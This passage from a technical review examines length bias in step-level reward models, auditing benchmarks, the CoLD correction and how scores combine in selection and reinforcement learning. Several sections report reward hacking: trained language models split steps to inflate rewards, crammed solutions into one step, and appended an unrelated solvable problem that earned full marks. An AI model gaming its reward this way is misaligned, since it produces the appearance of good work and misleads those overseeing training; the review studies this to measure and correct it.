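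Song and colleagues have models judge each step of the edited solution instead of using such pairs. The step-level models did worst on redundancy, averaging 50.5, compared with 64.2 on confident false claims. Random guessing scores 50. This is weak evidence of length bias because redundant steps are usually true, so a model trained to recognize correct steps would tend to approve them even without a length bias.

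PRMBench also does not follow the rule that errors persist, under which every step after the first error counts as wrong. Its solutions average 13.4 steps, with the first error at about step 7.8, so the rule would produce between six and seven wrong steps per solution. The actual average is 2.1, which means most steps after the first error are labeled "correct".

This weakens the length cue considerably. On average, about 11 steps per solution are labeled correct, about seven of them before the first error. When the first wrong step is compared with a correct step from the same solution, picking the shorter prefix is right only about 60% of the time, instead of always. Because some steps after the first error are labeled correct, a model can also lose points on PRMBench for giving low scores to everything after a mistake, which Jia and colleagues would count as right.

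Several step-level models, including Math-Shepherd, caught late errors in a solution more often than early ones, while the proprietary language models caught both at about the same rate. A score that falls as the prefix grows would produce this pattern, but that is unlikely to explain Math-Shepherd's results because it raised false alarms on early steps. Late errors could also be easier to spot because they have more earlier steps to contradict.

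### Length controls for agent runs

Plan-RewardBench is a more recent attempt to control length in tests of agents that use software tools. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paired good and bad runs on the same task with the same tools. The runs have 2 to 64 turns, with an average of 10.6.

They took three measures against superficial cues. They grouped candidates by length and by the share of text from tools, and took these groups into account when forming pairs. They included bad runs written in a similar style to the good ones. They also made some bad runs by changing a little of the agent's own text in a highly rated run, for example so that it relies on an outdated condition. The tool calls and their results stay unchanged, so the length barely changes.

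Small edits control length most tightly, but about 70% of the runs are ordinary attempts by various language models, with whatever lengths the models produced. Grouping runs coarsely by length can also leave a length difference between the good and bad runs in a group. If a group covers runs of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, every good run could have 1,100 tokens and every bad one 1,900, and a length-only baseline would still be right every time.

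Whether the bad run is likely to be longer or shorter also depends on the type of task. In planning tasks, a common fault is repeating unnecessary tool calls, which makes the bad run longer. In tasks where a tool fails, some bad runs are likely to be longer than a good recovery because the agent blindly retries the same call, and others are likely to be shorter because it gives up too soon. The average length gap over the whole benchmark could therefore be near zero while length still predicts which run is bad within each type of failure.

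Wang and colleagues report that reward models and language-model judges all became much less accurate on long runs, but this drop in accuracy is not in itself a length bias.

### How to audit a test for length

Anyone who publishes a test made of pairs can check it for length in an afternoon. The first figures to report are the average length gap and the share of pairs in which the better candidate is longer. For step-level models, these figures should be reported separately for each of the three kinds of length and for each category of error, since PRMBench shows how much the categories can differ.

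The second is the accuracy of a length-only baseline that prefers either the longer or the shorter candidate, whichever works better. Both directions matter because a test on which the longer candidate wins 10% of the time is as easy to solve by length as one on which it wins 90%. If the better direction differs between categories, as it may between redundant steps and circular logic, the baseline should be allowed to use a different direction for each.

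Tests that ask for the first wrong step need a different baseline. One option is to flag the first step longer than a token cut-off chosen on separate data. Another is to pick the same step every time. In PRMBench that would be step 5, where errors of every kind are most common. Both baselines can be scored with the same F1 measure as the reward models.

The third figure is each reward model's accuracy on the pairs where the better candidate is longer and on those where it is shorter, with the number of pairs in each group. The counts matter because one group can be small. If the wrong step is longer in 90% of 500 pairs, only 50 pairs remain for the opposite case, and the standard error there is about 7 percentage points. A plain average of the two accuracies weights both groups equally, so a model can't score higher just because one group is larger.

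A test with a low length-only baseline can still contain other shortcuts. In the Lean proof data described earlier, the cue was the order of the candidates, which a check of lengths alone could have missed.

PRM800K has a similar problem because the labels in most of its faulty solutions end at the first wrong step. The last labeled prefix is therefore wrong, and all the earlier ones are free of errors. A test that pairs prefixes within those solutions can be solved by always choosing the earlier prefix. Pairing alternative steps that follow the same prefix avoids this, but their token counts still have to be checked.

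## What happens to a step's score when only its wording is lengthened

Long steps usually differ from short ones in more than length, so a high score for a long step is weak evidence of length bias. A more direct test is to lengthen a step without changing its meaning and compare the two scores. Zheng and colleagues ran this test on step-level reward models in *CoLD* (July 2025, since revised), then built a correction for the bias they found.

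### Longer versions of the same step

The experiment started with existing solutions to problems from MATH500, a set of competition problems, and GSM-Plus, a set of variations on grade-school problems. The language models Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MetaMath-Mistral-7B and MuggleMath-13B had written the solutions.

The researchers lengthened the steps either by writing each one out twice or by having the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite it in more words. They told DeepSeek to expand each step slightly, keep the number of steps the same and leave any mistakes uncorrected. In one example, "Figure out r" became "Determine the value of r". A manual check of 300 pairs found that 95.3% had kept their meaning. The other 14 pairs could have raised some scores for good reason, for instance if DeepSeek had corrected an error, but they are too few to explain a general rise.

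Steps got higher scores when DeepSeek lengthened their wording. Zheng and colleagues show this only in two plots of score against length, one for the original steps and one for the longer versions. They don't report the average increase, a correlation or how many steps scored higher, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The experiment holds only one of the three kinds of length fixed, the number of steps. Lengthening every step also lengthens the prefix, so the higher scores could come from longer steps, longer prefixes or both. Lengthening only the latest step, and then only the earlier ones, would separate the two effects.

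Repeating a sentence is a cleaner test of length than rewriting the step in more words, because repetition can't make an argument clearer. A wordier version might state a reason that the original left out, and a reader could reasonably prefer it. The plots show the wordier versions, so the score differences in them might partly reflect added reasons rather than length.

### Effects of the rewriting itself

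A language model asked to change one feature of a step may also change its tone, grammar or layout. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to change whether a film review began with a vowel and to leave everything else alone. The score of one review full of typing errors rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also fixed the errors. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole gain of 2.0 to the first letter.

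The remedy is to rewrite the text twice and compare the two rewrites. When GPT-4o changed the opening of the review back, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions had clean spelling, so comparing them correctly showed that the first letter made no difference. The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the feature under study.

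The experiment in *CoLD* could separate the effect of length from that of DeepSeek's style by having DeepSeek shorten its own long versions again. Suppose an original step scores 0.70, the long version 0.80 and the shortened one 0.77. Length would account for 0.03 of the increase and DeepSeek's style for the other 0.07. Zheng and colleagues rewrote each step only once, so their plots combine the two effects.

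A later experiment found almost no effect of length. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, had GPT-4o alter solutions from *ProcessBench* and measured the average change in the score of the whole solution, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Different wording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
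| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the problem changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |

Adding words and removing words both lowered the scores slightly, which suggests that the rewriting mattered more than the length. In a direct comparison of the two kinds of rewriting, similar to the one Reber and colleagues propose, Skywork scores the longer version 0.01 higher and Qwen scores both the same. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models have largely overcome the length bias found in reward models that score whole responses.

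Average changes in probability can hide a bias, though, because scores near 0 or 1 move little even when the log-odds shift substantially. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a score of 0.50 to 0.73, but a score of 0.99 only to 0.996. When several good candidates all score close to 1, a shift that small can still change which one ranks first. Tiwari and colleagues also used only one score per solution (the lowest step score for Qwen and the last for Skywork), which can miss changes in the other steps.

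The two studies' results may also differ because they tested different models. Fein and colleagues found that an old whole-response model favored wordy answers, while newer ones penalized them, so the direction and size of the bias may also vary among step-level models. A correction that assumes longer steps score too high would worsen the bias in a model that already scores them too low.

### What the correction is meant to subtract

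Zheng and colleagues base their correction on a causal diagram. In it, the text of a step determines its length and correctness, and both affect the score, as do other features such as fluency. In an ideal model, length would not directly affect the score. The diagram has no arrow between length and correctness, but the researchers accept that the two can be related, since a very short step often fails to convey valid reasoning.

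To remove the effect of length, they would like to compare a step with an imaginary one that has the same length but no correct reasoning in it:

effect of correctness = score(this correctness, this length) − score(no correctness, this length).

Suppose a correct step scores 0.80 in a short version and 0.90 in a long one, while empty steps of the same lengths score 0.10 and 0.20. Subtracting the empty step's score from the correct step's leaves 0.70 at both lengths, so the bias cancels. It doesn't cancel if length raises the scores of correct steps more than those of empty ones. If the empty steps scored 0.10 and 0.12, the differences would be 0.70 and 0.78, and the longer version would still have an advantage.

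Nobody can write a step with all its reasoning removed and its length unchanged, so Zheng and colleagues estimate the second score. They train a small network, the bias estimator, to respond to length. The corrected score of a step is

corrected score = r × u − c × u − α × length.

Here r is the reward model's score, u is the sigmoid of the bias estimator's output, and length is the number of tokens in the step. The constants c and α set the strength of the correction.

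The product r × u represents the score before length bias is removed. Subtracting c × u removes what the estimator attributes to length and wordy style. The last term applies a fixed penalty per token. Zheng and colleagues added it because a neural network can behave unpredictably on steps much longer than those it was trained on.

The formula is easier to follow when rearranged:

corrected score = u × (r − c) − α × length.

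Zheng and colleagues define r, the reward model's rating of a step, as a number between 0 and 1, and recommend c = 1.1 as a setting that works reasonably well everywhere. The bracket is then negative for every step, so a larger u always lowers the corrected score. With c = 0.7, which worked best for solutions by MetaMath, a larger u lowers the score when r is below 0.7 and raises it when r is above 0.7.

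Take two correct versions of Maya's third step: "Together they cost 22 dollars" and the 19-word version about adding the pens to the notebooks. Suppose the reward model gives them 0.90 and 0.94, and the estimator gives them 0.30 and 0.37. With c = 1.1, α = 0.0001 and words in place of tokens, both corrected scores are about −0.061. The short wrong version, with r = 0.06 and u = 0.30, gets −0.31. The correction has removed the advantage of the wordy version while keeping the wrong one well below both. (All the scores are invented.)

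In this example, the per-token penalty lowers the score by only 0.0014 for fourteen extra words, and the rest of the change comes from the estimator. At α = 0.1, the penalty for the same words would be 1.4, more than the whole range of r.

### Training the two networks

The reward model is a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct trained on the right-or-wrong labels in PRM800K. The bias estimator is a smaller Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. The estimator also reads the step, so it could learn to predict correctness. Subtracting its output from the reward model's score would then remove part of what the score is supposed to measure.

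To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues scramble the estimator's input. They shift each token at random by up to five places in the model's vocabulary list, which changes many of the words but not the number of tokens. Without these shifts, accuracy fell from 49.2% to 47.2% on MATH500 and from 73.8% to 71.4% on GSM-Plus. Shifts of up to 10 or 15 places worked about as well.

In joint training, both networks learn at once from three terms:

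loss = cross-entropy of r × u + 0.1 × ρᵣ² − 0.5 × ρᵤ².

The cross-entropy term fits the combined score r × u to the labels. ρᵣ is the correlation between the reward model's score and step length, and training pushes it toward zero. ρᵤ is the same correlation for the estimator's output (before the sigmoid), and training pushes it away from zero. The subtraction happens only when the model is in use. Zheng and colleagues reason that human labels may favor wordy steps, so the combined score should first fit the labels, including any such bias.

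The ρᵣ term in the loss penalizes any correlation between score and length, including one that correctness explains. The causal argument only requires that scores stay the same when length changes and correctness doesn't. If right steps are longer than wrong ones in the training data, even perfectly accurate scores would correlate with length, and this term would make them less accurate. The weight of 0.1 limits this effect, since a correlation of 0.5 adds only 0.025 to the loss.

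The formulas also leave two details open. The loss squares ρᵤ, so it rewards an estimator whose output falls with length as much as one whose output rises, although the subtraction is meant for the second kind. The cross-entropy term puts r × u through another sigmoid, so if r really lies between 0 and 1, the result can't drop below 50% even for an obviously wrong step. The training code presumably uses an unbounded score for r, in which case (r − c) could be positive for some steps even at c = 1.1.

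Developers can also leave an existing reward model unchanged and train only the estimator. This took about three hours on a single consumer graphics card, compared with five hours on four data-center chips for joint training.

### Choosing among sixteen solutions

The main test is best-of-16, in which the reward model scores each of 16 solutions to a problem by its lowest step score and keeps the highest-scoring solution. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen solutions, averaged over MATH500 and GSM-Plus, with their average length in brackets.

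| Solutions written by | Uncorrected | CoLD without joint training | Full CoLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 57.9% (440) | 60.1% (315) | 61.5% (258) |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 48.2% (445) | 49.2% (308) | 49.3% (308) |
| MuggleMath-13B | 44.8% (350) | 45.5% (284) | 45.9% (276) |

With Llama's solutions, the full method raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points and cut length by 41%. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points for each of the other two.

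The 16 candidates were eight original solutions and a lengthened copy of each. If the uncorrected model usually picked the copy and the corrected model usually picked the original, the average length of the chosen solutions would fall sharply even if both models always chose the same underlying solution. Duplication alone doubles a solution's length, so this switch could explain much of the drop from 440 to 258.

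The gain in accuracy can't come from that switch, because a copy is almost always right or wrong along with its original. The corrected model must have chosen different solutions, and more of them were right. Accuracy is therefore the more informative of the two results, but the gain doesn't show that length bias caused the earlier mistakes, because joint training changes the whole reward model.

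Some of the gains are also small. On MATH500, accuracy with Llama's solutions rose from 44.8% to 49.2%, or 22 more problems out of 500. With MuggleMath's solutions and no joint training, it rose from 30.4% to 31.0%, or three more problems. Zheng and colleagues mark that increase as statistically significant, but a net gain of three problems on a single run could not reach the 5% level in a two-sided paired test.

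Zheng and colleagues also used Llama's solutions to compare *CoLD* with remedies designed for whole-response models. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) corrects scores after the model has produced them, and its two methods lowered average accuracy to 55.4% and 54.3%. (The table lists 47.2% for the second method, but the two results it averages, 39.0% and 69.6%, give 54.3%.) The adaptive method in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues) reached 57.6%. The best remedy, which trains a separate network to absorb the bias, reached 59.2%.

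On MATH500, Huang and colleagues' methods and Bu and colleagues' method all led to longer answers being chosen than with no correction, which a correction for wordiness should not normally do. These methods may adapt badly to step scores, especially when the lowest-scoring step decides the result, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well they work on complete answers.

### Which parts of the correction help

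Zheng and colleagues tested the parts separately on Llama's solutions:

| Parts in use | Average accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 440 |
| Length penalty | 58.2% | 398 |
| Bias estimator | 58.2% | 414 |
| Estimator and penalty | 60.1% | 315 |
| Estimator and joint training | 60.7% | 366 |
| All three | 61.5% | 258 |

The length penalty alone may not have helped. Its accuracy on MATH500 is 44.8% in the main results, the same as without correction, but 43.2% in the revised paper's ablation table. With the lower figure, its average accuracy would be 57.4%, slightly worse than without correction.

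Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from joint training with the estimator. Adding the penalty shortens the chosen solutions by another 108 but raises accuracy by only 0.8 points. The pattern is less clear for MetaMath's solutions, where joint training lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 38.6% to 37.2% but raised it on GSM-Plus from 59.8% to 61.4%.

Strengthening the penalty by raising α from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered average accuracy from 61.5% to 53.7% for Llama, from 49.3% to 35.3% for MetaMath and from 45.9% to 32.6% for MuggleMath, well below the uncorrected model in every case. A fixed penalty per token applies equally to padding and necessary calculations, so a large enough penalty ranks the shortest steps highest whether or not they are correct.

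The penalty also affects the three kinds of length unequally. It increases with the number of tokens in a step, and a solution's score is that of its worst step. Splitting one long step into three short ones would therefore reduce the penalty without removing any words.

All three generators had their best average accuracy at α = 0.0001, the setting used for the main results. If Zheng and colleagues chose it by looking at these same benchmarks, the reported gains are somewhat too high. The neighboring settings of 0.001 and 0.00001 gave 60.6% for Llama, so that result doesn't depend on the exact value of α. But for MetaMath they gave 47.9% and 48.1%, just below the uncorrected 48.2%.

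### Other reward models and other tests

Without joint training, the correction can be added to any existing step-level model. Zheng and colleagues tried it on three, with these changes in average accuracy:

| Reward model | Llama's solutions | MetaMath's solutions | MuggleMath's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 59.4 → 59.9 | 46.3 → 46.5 | 43.9 → 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 59.5 → 61.7 | 49.6 → 51.0 | 45.5 → 46.1 |
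| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 61.3 → 62.2 | 54.3 → 53.4 | 45.8 → 46.3 |

Eight of the nine changes are improvements, but only two exceed one point. Both are for the Qwen model, which Tiwari and colleagues found barely responded to wordiness. Either a very small bias was enough to change which candidate won, or the correction helped for some other reason. The wrong solutions in the pool may have had longer steps, for example, in which case favoring short steps would have helped on this test. A length-only baseline on the same candidates would help distinguish these explanations.

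EurusPRM-Stage1 computes its step scores as implicit rewards, so length affects them through the formula as well as through training. It was the only model that lost accuracy in any of the comparisons.

The full method also raised MATH500 accuracy when applied to solutions by stronger language models, from 85.2% to 90.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The chosen solutions were about 30% shorter.

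Zheng and colleagues tested the corrected scores in reinforcement learning by training a small language model with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem (six here) and reinforces those with above-average scores. They report better performance with the corrected scores. The main text and the appendix disagree about which language model they trained, and the appendix names Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

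On *ProcessBench*, *CoLD* did better than most of the step-level models that Zheng and colleagues list. Their table leaves out Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, although they use a model from that family elsewhere in the paper. *ProcessBench* results for it appear in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), and they are much higher. These are the F1 scores on the four parts of the benchmark:

| Part of the benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | CoLD | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
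|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school | 68.2 | 68.6 | 82.4 |
| MATH | 62.6 | 67.7 | 77.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 50.7 | 56.0 | 67.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 44.3 | 51.3 | 66.3 |
| Average | 56.5 | 60.9 | 73.5 |

The closest comparison is with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which was trained on the same human labels. *CoLD* scores 0.4 points higher on grade-school problems and 5 to 7 points higher on the harder sets. Harder problems tend to have longer solutions, so a length correction could produce this pattern. But another team trained the comparison model, and other training choices may account for the gaps. The right baseline would be Zheng and colleagues' own model without the correction, which the table doesn't include.

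### From wordy steps to reversed rankings

The main models in *CoLD* were trained on steps individually labeled right or wrong, so the results apply to models trained on preference pairs only by analogy. With individual labels, a model can use any difference between right and wrong steps across the whole dataset. If hard problems have longer steps and more mistakes, it can learn that long steps tend to be wrong, even when right and wrong steps in the same problem are equally long. It would not learn this from pairs that share a prefix.

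Pairwise training can also make the length cue easier to learn. This happens when the chosen step is slightly longer in most pairs, but large differences between problems hide the pattern in the pooled data. A pair-trained model could therefore have a weaker or stronger length bias than the models in *CoLD*, or a bias in the other direction.

The lengthening experiment compares a step with a longer version of itself, so neither is worse and there is no ranking to reverse. A reversal requires the bonus for length to exceed the penalty for being wrong. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often a short correct solution scores higher than a lengthened wrong one. They could check this with the data they already have, since DeepSeek kept the mistakes when it lengthened the wrong solutions.

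Tiwari and colleagues come closer to testing reversal when they add false assumptions to solutions, because the additions make the solutions both worse and slightly longer. Scores fell by an average of 0.78 with Qwen and 0.15 with Skywork, although many altered solutions kept nearly all of their score. The changes in Skywork's scores had a standard deviation of 0.30. If those changes followed a bell curve, the longer, worse version would score higher than the original about 31% of the time, which is a high error rate but not a reversal.

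## How length affects the use of step scores in selection and reinforcement learning

Choosing between solutions requires a single score for each, so the step scores must be combined. The rule for combining them has its own length effect, which can strengthen or cancel a length bias in the step scores.

### Four ways to combine step scores

The common rules for combining step scores take their product, minimum or mean, or use the last score. The product penalizes every extra step, falling to 0.60 after 10 steps that each score 0.95 and to 0.36 after 20. This penalty is correct if each step has its own 5% chance of being wrong, because a longer chain is then more likely to contain an error, but it is a bias if the extra steps come only from dividing the same text more finely.

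Scoring a solution by its lowest step score also penalizes longer solutions, but the effect is weaker. If the scores of correct steps are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the lowest of 5 averages 0.83 and the lowest of 20 averages 0.81. False alarms, where a correct step gets a low score, matter more because a single one gives the whole solution a low score, and longer solutions are more likely to contain one.

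Extra steps can raise a solution's mean score. Maya's four steps scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.06 and 0.04, which average 0.51. If the language model had split each of her first two steps into three, and each new step had scored the same as the original, the mean would rise to 0.74, while the lowest score would still be 0.04.

The last score ignores how many steps came before, but it carries the full effect of any drift as the prefix grows.

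Now take a model that overrates long steps, giving 0.97 to wordy steps and 0.93 to terse ones of the same quality. One solution has five terse steps and the other has twenty wordy ones:

| Rule | Five terse steps | Twenty wordy steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, mean or last score | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Product | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The product ranks the pair correctly only if the twenty-step solution is wrong, while the other three rules rank it correctly only if that solution is right. The product ranks the terse solution higher once the wordy one has 12 or more steps. A model that overvalues long steps can therefore undervalue long solutions, so a test of its step scores won't show whether its choices between solutions wrongly favor long or short ones.

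Training on preference pairs makes the size of the product's penalty on extra steps arbitrary. Adding 1 to every raw score leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, but it raises a score of 0.95 after the sigmoid to 0.98. The product is then 0.83 after 10 steps and 0.68 after 20, so the penalty can be mild or severe for the same training data. Ranking by the lowest or mean raw score avoids this problem if the shift is the same for every prefix, but training on pairs with a shared prefix doesn't guarantee that.

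In practice the choice of rule may matter little. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* compared all four and found only marginal differences, with the lowest-score rule slightly ahead. Its step-level models learned from separate right-or-wrong labels, so their scores had a fixed zero. When one language model writes several solutions to the same problem, their step counts may also differ too little for the rule to change which solution wins.

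### Errors that accumulate over steps

The same study compared step-level and whole-response reward models across 14 subjects, from law to engineering. Each came in two versions: one scores a solution directly, and the other writes a check of it first. On mathematics, the step-level model that scores directly beat its whole-response counterpart, as in earlier work. Across the 14 subjects, those two were about equal, and the step-level model that writes checks did worst.

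The researchers attribute part of this to length, and their argument starts from the product rule. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the error in a solution's log score is the sum of the errors at its steps. If those errors don't cancel, their variance grows with the number of steps T. The theorem puts a floor under the expected squared error:

expected squared error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T.

Here σ² is the minimum average variance of the step errors, k is the maximum distance in steps between two correlated errors, and ρ limits how strongly nearby errors can offset each other. With σ² = 0.01 and no correlation, the typical error in the log score is at least 0.2 for a 4-step solution and 0.4 for a 16-step one. The model's estimate of the probability that the solution is correct would then typically be off by a factor of at least about 1.2 and 1.5, respectively.

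The proof assumes that a correct last step implies that every earlier step is correct. It also needs σ² to exceed 2kρ, or the floor disappears. For whole-response models, the researchers simply assume that the variance of the error has a limit that doesn't depend on length. This builds in part of the contrast between the two kinds of model, since a long solution could be harder for a whole-response model too. The growth also depends on multiplying the step scores. If the errors are independent, averaging the log scores would make the random part of the error shrink as steps are added. The experiments used the lowest step score, which the theorem doesn't cover.

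The measurements give partial support. When the researchers grouped solutions by their number of steps, both step-level models lost more accuracy on long solutions than the whole-response models did. They also correlated each model's gain over majority voting in a subject with the average number of steps there:

| Reward model | Scores directly | Writes out a check first |
|---|---|---|
| Step-level | −0.06 | −0.61 |
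| Whole-response | 0.32 | 0.40 |

With 14 subjects, a correlation must be beyond about 0.53 in either direction to reach the usual 5% level, so only the −0.61 is significant. That model's training data causes another problem with length. The researchers had a language model write the checks and kept a check only if its verdicts matched the labels up to the first wrong step. If each verdict matches 90% of the time, 66% of checks on four correct steps pass the filter, but only 12% of checks on twenty do. The filter removed mostly long solutions, and the model gained least in the subjects where filtering had changed the mix of lengths most.

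### Solutions that recover from a mistake

Step-level models have a more specific weakness on solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer, which made up 15.3% of the cases in *ProcessBench*. Both step-level models were particularly bad at recognizing that the final answer was right. A larger base model improved the whole-response models but made the step-level ones worse.

This happens because the step-level models learned from each solution only up to its first wrong step, on the assumption that everything after it is wrong too. Their training data therefore contained no corrections labeled as good. When a reasoning model corrects a mistake, its solution is longer and often right, but the lowest step score and the product of the step scores both penalize it.

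Rejecting these solutions is an error if the score should predict whether the final answer is right, but it is correct under Jia and colleagues' definition. A right answer after a wrong step doesn't prove that the mistake was corrected, since the step may have been irrelevant or a second mistake may have canceled it. Because every solution in this test has a right answer, a model that approved all of them would get a perfect score. To check whether the whole-response models were only recognizing familiar answers, the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The scores dropped sharply, so they do depend on the reasoning.

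### Scores from different points of a run

A search often compares partial solutions of different lengths, for example to decide whether to extend a new branch or one already far along. These comparisons work only if scores mean the same thing at every depth.

In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding agents. They took one run by the language model Nemotron 3 Ultra on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and scored the unfinished run every 10 steps. The average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the runs and their final outcomes were the same throughout.

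If a score correctly predicted success, its average over a fixed set of runs would stay at the share of runs that succeed, even as individual predictions changed with new evidence. That share was about 59% in Yao and colleagues' main experiment with the same model. Because the average score instead rises with the step number, a score of 0.7 is well above average at step 10 but below average at step 100. A search that compared scores from different steps directly would therefore tend to keep the longer branch.

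The scores also became worse predictions, with their cross-entropy loss rising from 0.755 to 3.514. If 59% of runs succeed, giving every run a score of 0.59 would produce a loss of only 0.68, and giving every run 0.852 would produce 0.88. The rest of the increase must come from extreme scores that were wrong, mostly scores very close to 1 for failed runs.

The scores came from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself, prompted with a weighted list of criteria, such as whether the agent had found the relevant code and tested its changes. They did not come from a step-level reward model trained on preference pairs. Agents meet more of these criteria as they work, so the rise in scores may reflect visible progress more than the amount of text. Yao and colleagues call it a length bias, but they did not lengthen a run while holding its progress fixed.

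The problem could still affect models trained on pairs, because pairs with a shared prefix don't determine how scores compare between prefixes. Yao and colleagues avoid it by comparing candidates only at the same step, where a shift common to all of them cancels. Using the judge to choose among eight candidates per round, with up to 60 steps each, solved 67.6% of tasks, compared with 58.6% for a random choice and 63.4% for the best competing method. However, comparing candidates at the same step would not remove a preference for wordy steps.

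### What a trained model does with step rewards

Selection only chooses among existing candidate solutions, but reinforcement learning changes the language model that writes them, so the model can learn to produce whatever receives too high a reward. A small length effect that rarely changes which of 16 solutions is selected can then grow over hundreds of updates.

The simplest case is a reward that adds up the step scores. If the average correct step has a positive score, adding steps tends to increase the reward, and if it has a negative score, stopping early tends to increase it. Which of these happens depends on where zero falls on the score scale, and for a model trained on pairs that is arbitrary.

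Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, show how much depends on the formula. Their reward model writes out a check of each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. They trained it on synthetic labels, for which another language model checked each solution 16 times and the majority decided each step. They then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. One of their rewards was

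reward = 0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × verdict,

where the verdict is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Maya's solution has two correct steps out of four and a wrong answer, so it earns 0.20. Splitting its first two steps into six raises the share to six out of eight and the reward to 0.30, without fixing anything.

The language model learned this shortcut. Reward and step count rose together during training, and this reward formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues tried. They print two correct solutions to the same competition problem, one with 19 steps from update 80 and one with 39 steps from update 270. The later solution takes nine steps to set up the problem and convert two numbers to another base, compared with about three in the earlier one.

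A solution whose steps all pass already earns the full reward, so splitting its steps doesn't raise it. The incentive to split comes from solutions with at least one step marked wrong. It is strongest when all 16 attempts at a problem fail, because their rewards then differ only by the share of correct steps. GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which magnifies small differences. The habit of splitting steps presumably carried over from these problems to ones the model could already solve.

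With the same reward model, another formula had the opposite effect. It gives each correct step a reward of 1/K in a solution with K steps, subtracts the average step reward μ across all solutions, divides by the standard deviation σ, and adds up the results. For a solution whose steps are all correct, the total is

K × (1/K − μ)/σ = (1 − Kμ)/σ.

Each extra step lowers a solution's score by μ/σ. If μ is 0.1, a one-step solution gets 0.9/σ, a ten-step solution gets 0, and a twenty-step solution gets −1/σ. Without a penalty to prevent it, the language model learned to put its entire solution into a single step. The formula therefore determined the direction of the length effect, and neither result is evidence of a length bias in the reward model.

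Responses that grow longer during training do not necessarily indicate a length bias. When Rahman and colleagues left out their format rules, the language model learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the reward model graded that problem and gave full marks.

### Rewarding the text before the first error

Another approach uses the reward model only to locate the first error. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, treating the first step that scored below 0.8 as the error. By this measure, 88% of the wrong solutions in a sample began with at least one correct step, and on average the error came after 34% of the steps. Ordinary training on final answers discourages that correct work along with the mistake. Liu and colleagues instead assigned a value of 0.5 to the tokens before the error, 0 to the rest of a wrong solution,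 and 1 to a correct solution.

When the reward credited all the text before the error, the number of steps rose during training. The language model marked its steps by writing "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, so it controlled where they began. Suppose Maya's second and third steps were a single step: "Two notebooks at 5 dollars cost 10 dollars. Together they cost 24 dollars." The error makes the whole step wrong, so only the eight words of step 1 earn credit. Splitting the step puts the correct calculation in a separate step before the error, which doubles the credited text to 16 words.

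As a remedy, Liu and colleagues withheld credit from the last part of the correct text. This part has as many tokens as the problem statement, so small steps added just before the error usually earn nothing. Step counts fell substantially, although they show this only in a plot. Withholding credit from a fixed 200 tokens or a tenth of the response also gave better accuracy than crediting all the correct text, but using the length of the problem worked best. With that version, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 35.4% on eight benchmarks, compared with 33.7% for training on final answers alone.

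The cut also discards useful credit. Maya's problem statement has 27 words and her correct steps have 16, so her solution would get no credit for those steps. The cut also leaves some incentive to write more, since padding the early steps can push more of the correct text outside it.

### More steps or wordier steps

In both studies, language models exploited the number of steps. Neither study reports the average number of tokens per step, so they provide little evidence about whether the models also padded their steps. In the printed example from Rahman and colleagues, many of the later steps are very short, such as "This simplifies to b + 7." A reward model that overrated wordy steps would have encouraged longer ones.

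The two kinds of exploitation respond to different changes in the text:

| Reward | Splitting steps | Using more words per step |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps marked correct | Rises if correct steps are split and another is marked wrong | Changes only if a verdict changes |
| 1/K per correct step, minus the average | Falls when the average is positive | Changes only if a verdict changes |
| Product of step scores | Usually falls | Rises if the model overrates long steps |
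| Lowest step score | Stays about the same or falls | Rises if the model overrates long steps and the weakest step gets longer |
| Credit for text before the first error | More text earns credit if the split separates it from the error | More text earns credit if the words come before the error |

The per-token penalty in *CoLD*, which Zheng and colleagues also tried in reinforcement learning, discourages padding steps but not splitting them into more steps. A penalty on the number of steps discourages splitting, but steps can still be padded without penalty.

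Developers can tell which one they have by recording the number of steps and the tokens per step throughout training. They can also rescore finished solutions after moving only the step boundaries, and again after lengthening the wording with the boundaries fixed. If moving the boundaries changes the reward, the change comes from how the text is divided, because the words are the same.

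## Changing the training pairs to remove the length cue

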